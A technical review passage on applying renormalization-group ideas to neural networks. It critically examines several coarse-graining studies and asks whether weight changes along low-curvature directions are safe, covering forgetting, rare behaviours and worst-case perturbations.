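Information theory offers a general rule for choosing which states to keep. The physicists Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel developed a method that divides a system into a small region V, a buffer around it and a distant environment E. The method looks for a short summary H of the region that maximises

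I(H; E),

the mutual information between the summary and the environment. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The buffer excludes nearby parts, which would otherwise reward the summary for keeping local detail.

Suppose V contains two values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the summary has room for only one. The first matches a value in E 90 per cent of the time, and the second is unrelated to E. Keeping the first gives 0.53 bits of information about E, and keeping the second gives none. If the aim were only to reconstruct V, the two would be equally useful.

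This rule agrees with the RG where both apply. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) shows that, for physical systems described by a field theory, compression of this kind keeps the variables that are most relevant under the RG. However, that result does not define "distant" for a network.

For a language model, "distant" could mean far away in the text. The summary of a passage would then keep its topic and discard most of its grammar. If "distant" meant several layers later, the summary would keep whatever the later layers use, including the grammar needed to predict the next token. Greenspan and colleagues mention that researchers have extended the method to graphs, where distance is the number of links between two nodes. That does not help much in an ordinary layer, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes any two units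 in the same layer equally far apart.

Applying the rule to weights is even harder. Mutual information is defined only for quantities that vary, so one would again have to choose a distribution of networks.

### Objections to the analogy

Readers raised several of these difficulties in comments on *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier blog post from the same research programme. A field theorist asked, "So what's the regulator for AI interpretability?" A regulator removes the part of a calculation that causes trouble, for example by ignoring particles above a certain momentum. Physicists can justify this by arguing that their theory is valid only at low energies, and the reader wanted an equivalent justification for networks. The authors replied that in a discrete system one can choose a rule for merging variables instead. They suggested the ratio of depth to width as one cut-off and a scale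 in the data as another, but could not yet explain how the two fit together. Greenspan and colleagues now treat width as a setting that influences the kind of behaviour a network shows, rather than as a direction for coarse-graining.

Another reader argued that removing noise means deciding what matters, and that "purely from within the network, we have no principled way of doing so". For example, a language model might wander off topic and then return, and we couldn't tell from its token probabilities whether the digression mattered. The programme addresses this by having the analyst specify the observables. This is reasonable, but it means a network has a different coarse description for each set of observables.

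A third commenter questioned whether networks are uniform enough for such methods. The commenter imagined studying a tiger using only chemical measurements from shuffled locations in its body, and asked how the theory would "put the tiger back together". The authors replied that physicists also study non-uniform materials. In a metal with impurities, for example, they can treat the nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. The authors hope to describe a network's behaviour in the same way, as a few specific circuits on top of a statistical background. But this requires knowing which circuits are near, so they still need to define closeness.

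Attention makes that problem worse, because a single layer can connect any position in a text to any other. The RG can handle long-range interactions, but in physics these usually weaken with distance in a regular way, whereas attention can depend mainly on what the tokens are. One could instead measure closeness between features rather than positions, but there are several ways to do this and no natural choice among them.

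Researchers also disagree about which end of a network is coarse. An image classifier discards detail from layer to layer, which suggests that its input is fine and its output coarse. But training adds detail to a model that starts out simple, so the trained network could equally be the fine end. Greenspan and colleagues note that two published schemes make opposite choices. One removes the patterns that a network cannot learn from the available data, leaving the learnable ones at the coarse end. In the other, Bayesian renormalization, the coarse end is a random network that has learned nothing. Either choice is harmless if stated, but calling a feature "coarse" means little without naming the scheme.

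Having many schemes would matter less if they all led to the same result, as they often do in physics. Greenspan and colleagues describe the range of workable schemes there as "quite forgiving in practice". This is mainly because many detailed models approach the same fixed point, but they see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points. The blog *Fruit of Preterition* concludes that, without an equivalent of fixed points in networks, the method is only "coarse-graining inspired by RG". Greenspan and colleagues accept much of this, since they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. However, separation of scales does not depend on universality, so a proven bound for one network and one observable would be useful even if no other network shared the same coarse description.

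## What have attempts to coarse-grain networks found?

Even without an agreed definition, researchers have tried at least four ways of coarse-graining networks. They have treated each layer as one step of the renormalization group (RG), removed weights with little Fisher information, merged neurons in pairs, and removed patterns in the data that the network cannot learn.

### Layers as RG steps

The oldest of these ideas uses depth as the scale. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab constructed an exact mapping between a version of the RG devised by Leo Kadanoff and deep networks built from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple networks that learn the probability distribution of their inputs. The mapping shows that the two procedures can take the same mathematical form, but not that a trained network keeps the variables a physicist would keep.

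*Relevant and Irrelevant* (Haggi-Mani and Rish, 2026) tests a version of this idea on trained networks. In its account, each layer removes some of the variation in the activations and keeps what the prediction needs. The paper examines whether attention is a relevant or irrelevant addition to a network that otherwise has only MLP blocks.

An MLP block adds a correction f(x) to its activations x. If f(x\*) = 0, the block leaves x\* unchanged, so x\* is a fixed point. If activations start at a small displacement e from x\*, their displacement after one block is about (I + M)e, where M is the matrix of first derivatives of f at x\*. After n identical blocks, it is about (I + M)ⁿe. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ, each block multiplies the displacement by about 1 + μ. The fixed point is therefore stable if |1 + μ| < 1 for every eigenvalue.

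A transformer block applies attention A first:

x → x + A(x) + f(x + A(x)).

Let a = A(x\*) and b = f(x\* + a) be the two corrections at the old fixed point. If the new fixed point is at x\* + δ and δ is small, the total correction there must be zero:

a + b + M\*δ = 0, where M\* = (I + D_f)(I + D_A) − I.

D_A and D_f contain the first derivatives of A at x\* and of f at x\* + a. Solving for the shift gives

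δ = −(M\*)⁻¹(a + b).

Along an eigenvector of M\* with eigenvalue ν, the fixed point shifts by the corresponding part of a + b divided by −ν, and each block multiplies a small disturbance by about 1 + ν. If that part of a + b is 0.1 and ν is −0.5, the fixed point moves by 0.2 and each block halves a disturbance. If ν is −0.01 instead, the fixed point moves by 10 and a disturbance takes about 69 blocks to halve, though the formula is unreliable here because it assumes a small shift. Haggi-Mani and Rish classify attention as irrelevant if disturbances shrink in every direction, and relevant if they grow in at least one.

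Networks with and without attention were trained to fill in missing tokens in random sequences. The networks had six blocks, and the larger had about 300,000 parameters. Each 64-token sequence came from one of two Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. The correlation length, which measures how many tokens it takes for a token's influence on later ones to fade, was about 1.2 in one chain and 6.7 in the other.

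The table compares each network's loss with that of a model that uses only the overall frequency of each token. A negative number means the network's loss is lower. The table also gives the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy before the first block and after the last.

| | Correlation length 1.2 | Correlation length 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference, MLP only | −0.004 | +0.017 |
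| Loss difference, with attention | −0.002 | −0.195 |
| Effective dimensions, MLP only | 15.4 → 1.9 | 12.7 → 1.8 |
| Effective dimensions, with attention | 15.5 → 2.7 | 12.9 → 24.0 |

Attention made almost no difference to the loss on the short-correlation chain. On the long-correlation chain, it reduced the loss by 0.21, and the activations kept about 25 dimensions instead of collapsing to two. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that attention is relevant for long correlations and irrelevant for short ones, so its relevance depends on the data rather than the architecture.

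The main result can be described more simply, since a network with only MLP blocks processes each position separately and cannot use context. Adding attention will lower the loss whenever the context helps and the network can learn to use it. The networks with attention had no positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. As described, they had information about which tokens occurred in the sequence, but not about which ones were next to the gap. Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute the gain on the long-correlation chain to learned transition probabilities, but using those would require identifying the gap's neighbours. With positional information, attention might have helped on the short-correlation chain too.

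The experiments do not test the shift formula directly. The formula describes adding attention to a fixed MLP and applying the same block repeatedly, but the researchers trained the two networks separately and gave each block its own weights. They also never measured the eigenvalues of M\*. They count a small change from adding attention as agreement with the formula and a large change as a sign that the formula has broken down, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

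Measurements inside the networks gave mixed support. Removing the first layer's attention head moved the activations towards those of the MLP-only network over four times as much as removing any other head. This matches a prediction, although Haggi-Mani and Rish note that the first head also receives the most varied input. Attention should have changed little on the short-correlation chain, but the two networks' activations scored only 0.10 there on a standard similarity score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 on the long-correlation chain. A second, distance-based measure gave the opposite order.

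They also disturbed the input along each of the chain's eigenvectors. Some eigenvectors describe patterns that persist for many tokens, and others describe patterns that fade quickly. The network with attention should preserve the persistent patterns through more layers, while the MLP-only network should treat all patterns alike. On the long-correlation chain, disturbances faded over 1.3 to 6.8 layers with attention and over 1.8 to 2.3 layers without it. But the patterns did not fade in the predicted order. The correlation between a pattern's persistence in the chain and in the network was 0.44 with attention and 0.55 without it.

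*Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that MLP-only networks compress their activations on short-correlation chains but not on long-correlation ones, and called this selective coarse-graining. The later experiments did not reproduce this difference. The MLP-only network compressed its activations by similar factors on both kinds of chain, 8.1 and 7.1.

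Haggi-Mani and Rish say they do not claim universality, which would require different trained networks to share the same fixed-point structure. They also classify attention as a whole, so their analysis does not show which weights within it matter.

### Removing weights below a Fisher cutoff

Bayesian renormalization, the scheme that discards what the data cannot resolve, does act on parameters. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, describe it as learning in reverse. After T examples, the plausible parameter settings form approximately a bell curve around the trained ones, with covariance

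(1/T) F⁻¹,

where F is the Fisher matrix. Discarding examples lowers T and widens the curve, most of all along the sloppy directions. The coarse model's predictions are an average over all the settings under the wider curve. Berman and colleagues show that this widening follows a diffusion equation of the same form as one that physicists use for the RG, with the amount of data taking the place of length.

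Their experiment uses a much simpler rule, which sets a weight to zero if its diagonal Fisher entry is below a chosen cutoff Λ. The rule therefore removes individual weights, whereas the theory concerns directions in parameter space.

They tested the rule on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers. They removed weights only from the first half of the network, which had 15,680, and did not retrain the rest. The reconstructions remained good with more than half of these weights removed. The Fisher entries had a gap at about 0.1, and the error hardly changed until the cutoff reached it. Up to that point, the rule did better than removing weights at random or removing the smallest ones, but removing the smallest soon worked better at higher cutoffs.

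The gap may exist because many first-layer weights are attached to pixels that are almost always black. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so a weight attached to a pixel that is always black has a Fisher entry of exactly zero. The digits in this dataset mostly fit within the central 20 by 20 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, so almost half of the pixels are black nearly all the time. Training hardly changes the weights attached to these pixels from their random initial values, so a rule based on size would miss them. The Fisher rule is right to remove these weights, but finding them doesn't require the RG.

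In *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) applied a similar rule to a set of networks with about 2,000 units in their last hidden layer. The networks learned a quadratic function of two variables from 200 examples. They erased the effect of training on weights below the cutoff by redrawing those weights from their initial random distribution, rather than setting them to zero. The average loss was almost unchanged up to a critical cutoff and then rose steeply, along with the variation between networks. They also proved that, for one type of infinitely wide network, raising the cutoff is equivalent to a standard RG procedure in physics.

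Both experiments found a clear threshold, but large language models may not have one. The Fisher spectra of Pythia-1B's components have no gap, so any cutoff would be arbitrary.

Using diagonal entries causes a further problem. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, where the entries are 1 for a and 9 for b, a cutoff of 2 would set a to zero and make the output zero for every input. The rule also ignores the size of each weight, unlike the saliency used in Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight close to zero barely changes the network's output, even if its Fisher entry is large. This may be why removing the smallest weights worked better beyond the gap.

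Neither experiment rescales the network after removing weights. A weight counts as relevant if its Fisher entry exceeds the cutoff, and neither experiment tests whether its effect grows under repeated coarse-graining. In practice, the method is a form of pruning motivated by RG theory.

### Merging neurons in pairs

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tried a method closer to the one physicists use for magnets. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Their network of 500 hidden neurons learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Accuracy on new pairs of numbers rose fastest at about epoch 145, which they treat as a critical point.

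Each neuron's variable is the sum of its squared weights, and the coupling between two neurons measures how strongly their variables interact in the loss. The researchers arranged the neurons along a line according to these couplings, then merged neighbours in pairs to form 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members.

They summarised the couplings with two numbers. K₁ is the average strength between neighbours on the line, and K₂ is the average strength between neurons two places apart. They calculated both before and after merging for networks at 13 epochs and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then fitted

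K′ ≈ c + TK,

where K contains K₁ and K₂, and K′ contains their values after merging. The matrix T has rows (−0.45, 2.72) and (0.87, 0.40), and its eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62. Both are larger than 1 in size, so differences along both directions grow and both count as relevant.

Near a critical point, many quantities follow power laws, and RG theory predicts their exponents from such eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues calculated five exponents this way and compared them with direct measurements, for example of how the variation between training runs changes near epoch 145. The predictions and measurements differed by 1.2 to 9.7 per cent.

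The fit is much less secure than the agreement suggests. It nominally uses 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but the central combination and its two neighbouring epochs carry 90 per cent of the total weight. By the usual formula, this amounts to about 2.3 data points, and each row of the fit has three unknowns (two coefficients and a constant). Nearly any relationship would fit well under these conditions. The five predicted exponents also come from only two eigenvalues, so they are not five independent successes.

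T does not describe the merging itself very well either. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form one block and neurons 3 and 4 the next. The coupling between these blocks combines one pair of neighbours, two pairs two places apart, and one pair three places apart. If all couplings were positive, K₁′ would be roughly K₁ + 2K₂ plus a term for the last pair, so a stronger K₁ would increase K₁′, but the fitted coefficient of K₁ is negative. K₂′ depends only on neurons three to five places apart, so neither K₁ nor K₂ enters it directly. The second row of T can therefore only reflect how near and distant couplings changed together during training.

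Even the conclusion that both directions are relevant depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues describe each block by the average of its two neurons' variables. If they had used the total, every block coupling would be a quarter as large, the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. Physicists settle such choices by finding a rescaling that produces a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues do not show that the critical epoch corresponds to a fixed point.

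A separate test supports the idea that grokking follows a power law. The researchers trained 350 networks on versions of the task with seven different divisors in place of 97. After they rescaled training time by a power of the divisor, the accuracy curves nearly coincided. The best-fitting exponent was 1.50 by one method and 1.39 by another, close to the predicted 1.44. But this experiment changes the size of the task and does not merge neurons. Chen and colleagues coarse-grained only the table of couplings and did not build or run a network of 250 blocks, so it is unknown whether the coarse description could predict outputs.

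### Removing modes that the data cannot teach

The most complete RG calculation removes patterns in the network's output. It starts with infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour after training depends on a kernel. The kernel's eigenvectors, or modes, are patterns across inputs. If mode k has eigenvalue λₖ and its strength in the correct answers is yₖ, the average prediction after P training examples contains

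yₖ λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P),

where κ is the level of noise in training. With κ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the network learns 99 per cent of a mode with eigenvalue 0.1, half of one with eigenvalue 0.001 and 1 per cent of one with eigenvalue 0.00001.

In many real datasets, the eigenvalues fall approximately as a power of their rank, k^(−1−α). The network can then learn the modes up to about rank

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

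If yₖ² also follows a power law, k^(−1−β), the modes beyond k_P contribute an error proportional to k_P^(−β), and so to P^(−β/(1+α)). With α = β = 1, a hundred times as much data lets the network learn ten times as many modes and reduces this error to a tenth. This relationship is called a scaling law, and researchers have measured similar ones in large networks. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) recovers such laws by removing the modes the network cannot learn and keeping a theory of the others.

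Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step that this and earlier schemes lacked. They remove the highest-ranked modes, then renumber the rest to cover the original range. With α = 1, removing the upper half of the modes multiplies the effective ratio of data to noise, P/κ, by four. Because this ratio grows under coarse-graining, physicists would call it a relevant parameter.

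Finite width, or a loss other than squared error, adds terms to the theory. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study one that depends on the fourth power of the error. In their main case, its strength grows by a factor between ℓ^(2β−1) and ℓ^(2β) when the number of modes falls by a factor of ℓ. They need a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval, because the modes are discrete and the term connects all of them, whereas interactions in a typical physical system are local.

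The extra term is also relevant, so it matters more as one removes modes. But the removal stops at k_P, which rises with more data, so more data leaves fewer modes to remove and the extra term grows less. Wide networks that behave differently when data are scarce should therefore become more alike as data increase, and all should approach the infinitely wide network. This makes sense because the fourth power of a small error is much smaller than its square. Reducing an error from 1 to 0.1 divides its square by 100 and its fourth power by 10,000.

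This form of universality comes from an RG calculation, whereas the similarities between trained language models are so far only observations. It applies to networks that are close to infinitely wide and to data with power-law spectra. Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest that it could also help choose training settings, because a system with little data and one with much more can lie on the same RG trajectory and then behave similarly. However, the theory averages over many trained networks and datasets, so the terms it classifies describe the whole collection and do not correspond to particular weights.

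### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | Scale | What it removes | Largest network | Result with most support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Haggi-Mani and Rish) | Depth | Variation in activations | About 300,000 parameters | Attention lowers the loss only on the long-correlation chain |
| Fisher cutoff (Berman and colleagues, Howard and colleagues) | Fisher information | Single weights | About 31,000 weights | Loss is nearly constant up to a threshold |
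| Neuron blocks (Chen and colleagues) | Position on a constructed line | Differences within pairs of neurons | 500 neurons, about 146,000 weights | Grokking curves for different task sizes nearly coincide after rescaling |
| Kernel modes (Peraza Coppola and colleagues) | Kernel eigenvalue | Patterns that the data cannot teach | Theory of very wide networks | Agreement with known scaling laws |

Only the Fisher cutoff singles out parameters of a given trained network, but it uses the least of RG, since the experiments neither rescale the network nor follow how its parameters change. The kernel theory uses more of RG but doesn't single out parameters. The two could be combined in a linear model, because each kernel mode corresponds to one parameter direction. The kernel of an ordinary deep network changes during training, so researchers would have to work out this correspondence again for each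 trained network.

The networks tested were also small. The largest had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and none processed natural language.

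## Can a direction that looks free be changed safely?

Sloppy directions are identified by measuring how small changes affect a network at one moment in its training, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. If moving along these directions hardly affects the network, engineers could use them to compress it, edit it or teach it something new without damaging what it can already do. But practical changes are often large, and their effects may differ from those of small ones. The average may also hide damage to behaviours that are rare but important, and developers often train a network further, which may change which directions are sloppy.

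### Random changes and the worst change

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's weights can move before its abilities fail by adding random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 left accuracy unchanged at 84 per cent on mathematics problems and 76 per cent on general questions, but coding ability was more fragile.

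| Standard deviation of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

The region where scores hardly change is called a basin. It was nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, barely had one.

They then used gradients to search for the most damaging change of a given length. In all three models they searched, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Random tests had not revealed this, just as randomly removing components had not revealed the damaging combinations in the four-layer language model.

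For small changes, the Fisher matrix explains the gap. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that a step of length ε in a random direction raises the expected loss by about

ε² Tr(F) / 2n,

where n is the number of parameters and Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues. A step of the same length along the stiffest direction raises it by ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the trace is 1,000 times λ₁. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the worst step then does 7.6 million times as much damage as a random one, so it can be about 2,800 times shorter and still do the same harm.

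Real updates fall between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved the 7-billion-parameter model towards an official fine-tuned version of itself, its scores held up about as well as under random noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset less like the model's earlier training data, gave a narrower basin. The length of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares random noise with a targeted edit in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two changes had similar lengths, 404 and 443, but the model scored 74.0 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU after the noise and 66.8 per cent after the edit.

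The basin also depends on what is measured. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on likelihood instead of right and wrong answers, they found a smooth curve without a flat floor. Inside the basin, the wording of the model's answers often changed while the final result stayed correct. A flat score shows that few answers switched between right and wrong, but the change may still have had other effects.

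They also prove a bound that holds in every direction, which is the kind of guarantee that separation of scales requires. It concerns a model's average score after adding noise of standard deviation σ to its weights. A further change of length ‖d‖ can lower that average by at most

‖d‖ / (√(2π) σ).

With σ = 0.003, the guarantee limits the possible fall to less than ten percentage points only for changes shorter than 0.00075. The random noise that left the mathematics score unchanged was about 130 long, more than 170,000 times that limit. A second, tighter bound also gives little protection once the change is longer than a few times σ. The guarantee is valid, but it covers only changes far smaller than those the model usually tolerates.

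### Many small effects add up

A direction can be harmless to change individually and still contribute to a harmful change. If we take a step of length s along each of K eigenvectors, the loss at a minimum rises by about

½ s² (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K).

Suppose one stiff direction has an eigenvalue of 1, and a million sloppy directions each have an eigenvalue of 0.00001. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 in each chosen direction.

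| Directions changed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| The stiff direction | 0.005 |
| 1 sloppy direction | 0.00000005 |
| 1,000 sloppy directions | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 sloppy directions | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 sloppy directions | 0.05 |

Each of the million sloppy directions has an eigenvalue 100,000 times smaller than that of the stiff direction, but together they raise the loss ten times as much. The loss grows with the sum of the eigenvalues, so checking only the largest eigenvalue would miss the problem.

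This assumes a fixed step in each direction. If the total length of the change is fixed instead, spreading it over more directions shortens each step. A total length of 0.1 spread evenly over the million sloppy directions would raise the loss by 0.00000005. Rounding all the weights to a less precise format resembles the fixed-step case, because every weight moves and the total length grows with the number of weights.

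*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes how to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues without computing any of them, by averaging the rise in loss over small random changes to the parameters. Repeating the measurement with larger changes shows how far the local estimate holds, but only for random directions. Ji and colleagues did this with Pythia-1B.

### Changes that help one task and hurt another

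An average can also stay the same because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random weight changes by their effect on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry. The rankings were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was lower in larger models. They conclude that many of the changes improve one task at the expense of others. However, measurement error would also lower the correlation, because noise in the scores would alter each task's ranking.

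Two later studies give reason for caution about the specialists. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports drawing 300 random changes for each of 18 models and keeping the 20 that did best on a set of GSM8K word problems. On new problems, some of the 20 still improved on the original in 12 models, but on average only a fifth did. Much of the apparent improvement in individual models was therefore luck.

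Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from combining the best random weight changes, then obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of a frozen model a fixed random bias toward some tokens over others, kept the copies that did best on a small set of problems, and combined their answers by vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Changing the weights gave 74.7 per cent with the same number of random draws and 80.7 per cent with five times as many. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

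Dufour and colleagues show that the gains do not require useful specialists near the original weights, though they do not rule out such specialists. They also show that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores of possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, even a small shift can change which one is chosen, and that can change the rest of the answer.

### Rare behaviour in a quiet direction

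Averaging also dilutes the effects of rare behaviours, as it did for rare tokens and memorised examples. Springer and colleagues avoid this by defining a separate Fisher matrix for each skill, using only inputs that require that skill.

A network can change little on average but a lot on rare inputs. Let D be the average KL divergence between the original and changed networks, and let p be the share of inputs that involve a particular behaviour. Divergence is never negative, so the average on those inputs can be at most D/p. If D is 0.001, this limit is 0.01 for a behaviour that occurs on one in ten inputs. The limit is 1 for a behaviour that occurs on one in a thousand, which allows a large change, and 1,000 for one in a million, which rules out almost nothing.

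Enlarging a random sample is a slow way to catch rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, a sample of 100,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. It would take three million inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once, and one example is too few to measure the behaviour.

The answer can also be rare, even if the input is common. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability one in a million, and a change raises that to one in ten thousand. The answer is now a hundred times as common, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0001. In a service that handles ten million such requests a day, the answer would appear about 1,000 times a day instead of 10.

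To test for such effects, researchers need many inputs that bring out the behaviour and a direct measure of it, such as the probability of the rare answer, rather than an average. They then have to apply the planned change at full size. To call a whole set of directions safe, they also have to search the set for damaging combinations and check what they find on inputs not used in the search.

Even a test like this covers only the behaviours someone thought to include. The edit that removed memorised text by deleting low-curvature weights also damaged arithmetic, and average perplexity on other text would not have revealed that damage. Safety behaviour can also depend on small parts of a model's weights.

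### Learning in the sloppy directions

Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which makes weights harder to change if they matter to earlier tasks. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) writes the training loss as

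L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θ\* contains the weights after the earlier task, Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each weight is in effect on a spring, with a stiffer spring for a more sensitive weight.

The diagonal entries miss the effect of changing weights together. In the two-weight network at (3, 1) with E[x²] = 1, these entries are 1 and 9. The table compares the penalty, before multiplying by λ, with the value from the full Fisher matrix.

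| Step | Penalty from diagonal entries | Value from full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (3t, −t), the free direction | 18t² | 0 |
| (t, 3t), the stiff direction | 82t² | 100t² |

The method therefore resists a change that has no first-order effect on the output and slightly underestimates the cost of the one that matters.

Protecting what a network has already learned also leaves less capacity for new tasks. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that large Fisher values or a large λ can make later tasks slower or harder to learn. The Fisher entries from successive tasks add up, so the penalty for changing the parameters grows. *NORACL* (2026) repeats a derivation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues showing that, in a simple model with random inputs and a fixed network size, the share of new information the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

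Newer methods use the Fisher matrix more selectively. Zhou and colleagues took neural operators trained on physical simulations and fine-tuned them on laboratory measurements. For each layer, they found the stiffest directions on simulated data and assembled them into a matrix U. They then removed the part of every gradient g that lay along those directions:

g − UUᵀg.

They tested the method on four types of network, with 3.5 to 50.4 million parameters, and three physical systems. It improved most measures and reduced error in the broad patterns by up to 32 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were clearest where the measurements differed most from the simulations. This is good evidence that avoiding stiff directions can preserve useful behaviour, but only in fairly small networks where broad patterns were the main thing to preserve.

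Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, used Fisher information to choose training documents. They trained two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on medical text. With ordinary selection, the weights' Fisher entries tended to shrink if they were large before training, and changed little if they were small. They interpret the shrinkage as damage to existing abilities. Noise alone probably caused some of the shrinkage, because the largest estimates tend to be too high. But the entries shrank less with their own method, so noise does not explain all of it.

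The method gives each document two scores, one emphasising the part of its gradient along high-Fisher weights and the other the part along low-Fisher weights. The method then selects documents whose gradients are large and varied by both measures. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, training on one billion selected tokens gave better medical performance and less forgetting than training on ten billion tokens under a strategy that mixed in general text.

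This is a substantial saving, but it does not show that a model should learn only in sloppy directions, because the selection rule also favours large gradients along stiff ones. Zhao and colleagues define the Fisher matrix using a reference sample that represents the abilities they want to keep, so an ability missing from that sample is not deliberately protected.

Researchers can also directly measure how far an update can go before it harms older abilities. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) calculated an update for OLMo-2 7B from a mixture of mathematics and general web text. They then increased its size until the loss on another dataset rose above its starting value. This method usually needs only five or six loss evaluations and no second derivatives.

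When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the largest safe step for web text was about a tenth of that for other tasks. The two were about equal when web text made up 70 per cent of the mixture. Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. MMLU scores held up best with steps below the safe limit, but GSM8K scores usually improved most with steps above it. Safe steps were therefore not always large enough for the new skill.

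Another approach is to enlarge that region beforehand. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters while adding random noise to its weights at every step. This widened its basin, and the model forgot less during later fine-tuning than versions trained with three other methods. It is still unclear whether this works for much larger models.

### Stiff directions change during training

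The Fisher matrix describes the network at one set of weights, and training changes those weights. In the two-weight network, a long step along the free direction can reduce the output to zero because the stiff direction, (b, a), turns as the weights change. Recalculating the stiff direction after every tiny step, and staying perpendicular to it, would keep the output constant.

Springer and colleagues identify a related problem, in which training starts perpendicular to a protected direction and later turns towards it. Suppose a new task has the loss

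L(x, y) = −x − cxy,

and an earlier skill depends only on y. At x = y = 0, the gradient has no y component, so the first step leaves the skill alone. But once x has grown to about t, the gradient starts to push y as well, and y reaches about ½ct². If the earlier skill's loss is ½λy², it rises by about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

They prove a general version of this result for training without continuous protection, and argue that checking only the first update gives false reassurance. Removing the y component from every gradient, as Zhou and colleagues' method does, would prevent the drift in this example. But that method calculates the stiff directions only once, so it would not prevent errors that arise because those directions have turned.

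Forgetting may also happen mostly near the start of fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that several language models forgot rapidly early on and then stayed fairly stable. If that pattern is common, protection against forgetting has to begin with the first steps.

### Same outputs, different responses to training

A change that leaves a network's output exactly the same can still affect further training. The weights (3, 1) and (30, 0.1) give the two-weight network the same output on every input. Suppose we train both versions on data that follow y = 2x, with E[x²] = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. After one step, the product ab falls from 3 to about 2.90 in the first version, slightly closer to the target of 2, but to about −6.0 in the second, far past the target.

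*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, from November 2026, examines this problem in a one-layer transformer learning addition with remainders. It treats two checkpoints (saved versions of a network) as equivalent for a particular intervention and time span if they respond alike when training continues. The intervention tripled weight decay for 200 steps. It was run three times from each of 114 checkpoints, each time paired with an otherwise identical run without the change.

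After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93 per cent of the relevant variation in the response, and random differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest. The response over that span was therefore reproducible for a given checkpoint. The share due to checkpoints fell to 59 per cent after 1,000 steps and 53 per cent after 2,000.

The next question was whether measurements of the network could identify checkpoints that would respond alike. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and optimiser predicted some of the variation within a training run. Matching checkpoints from different runs on these measurements reduced the average difference in response by 16.1 per cent compared with matching only on weight size, loss and related measures. But the reduction was at least as large in 30 of 100 placebo tests, which kept the part of each measurement that weight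 size and loss could predict and shuffled the rest between runs.

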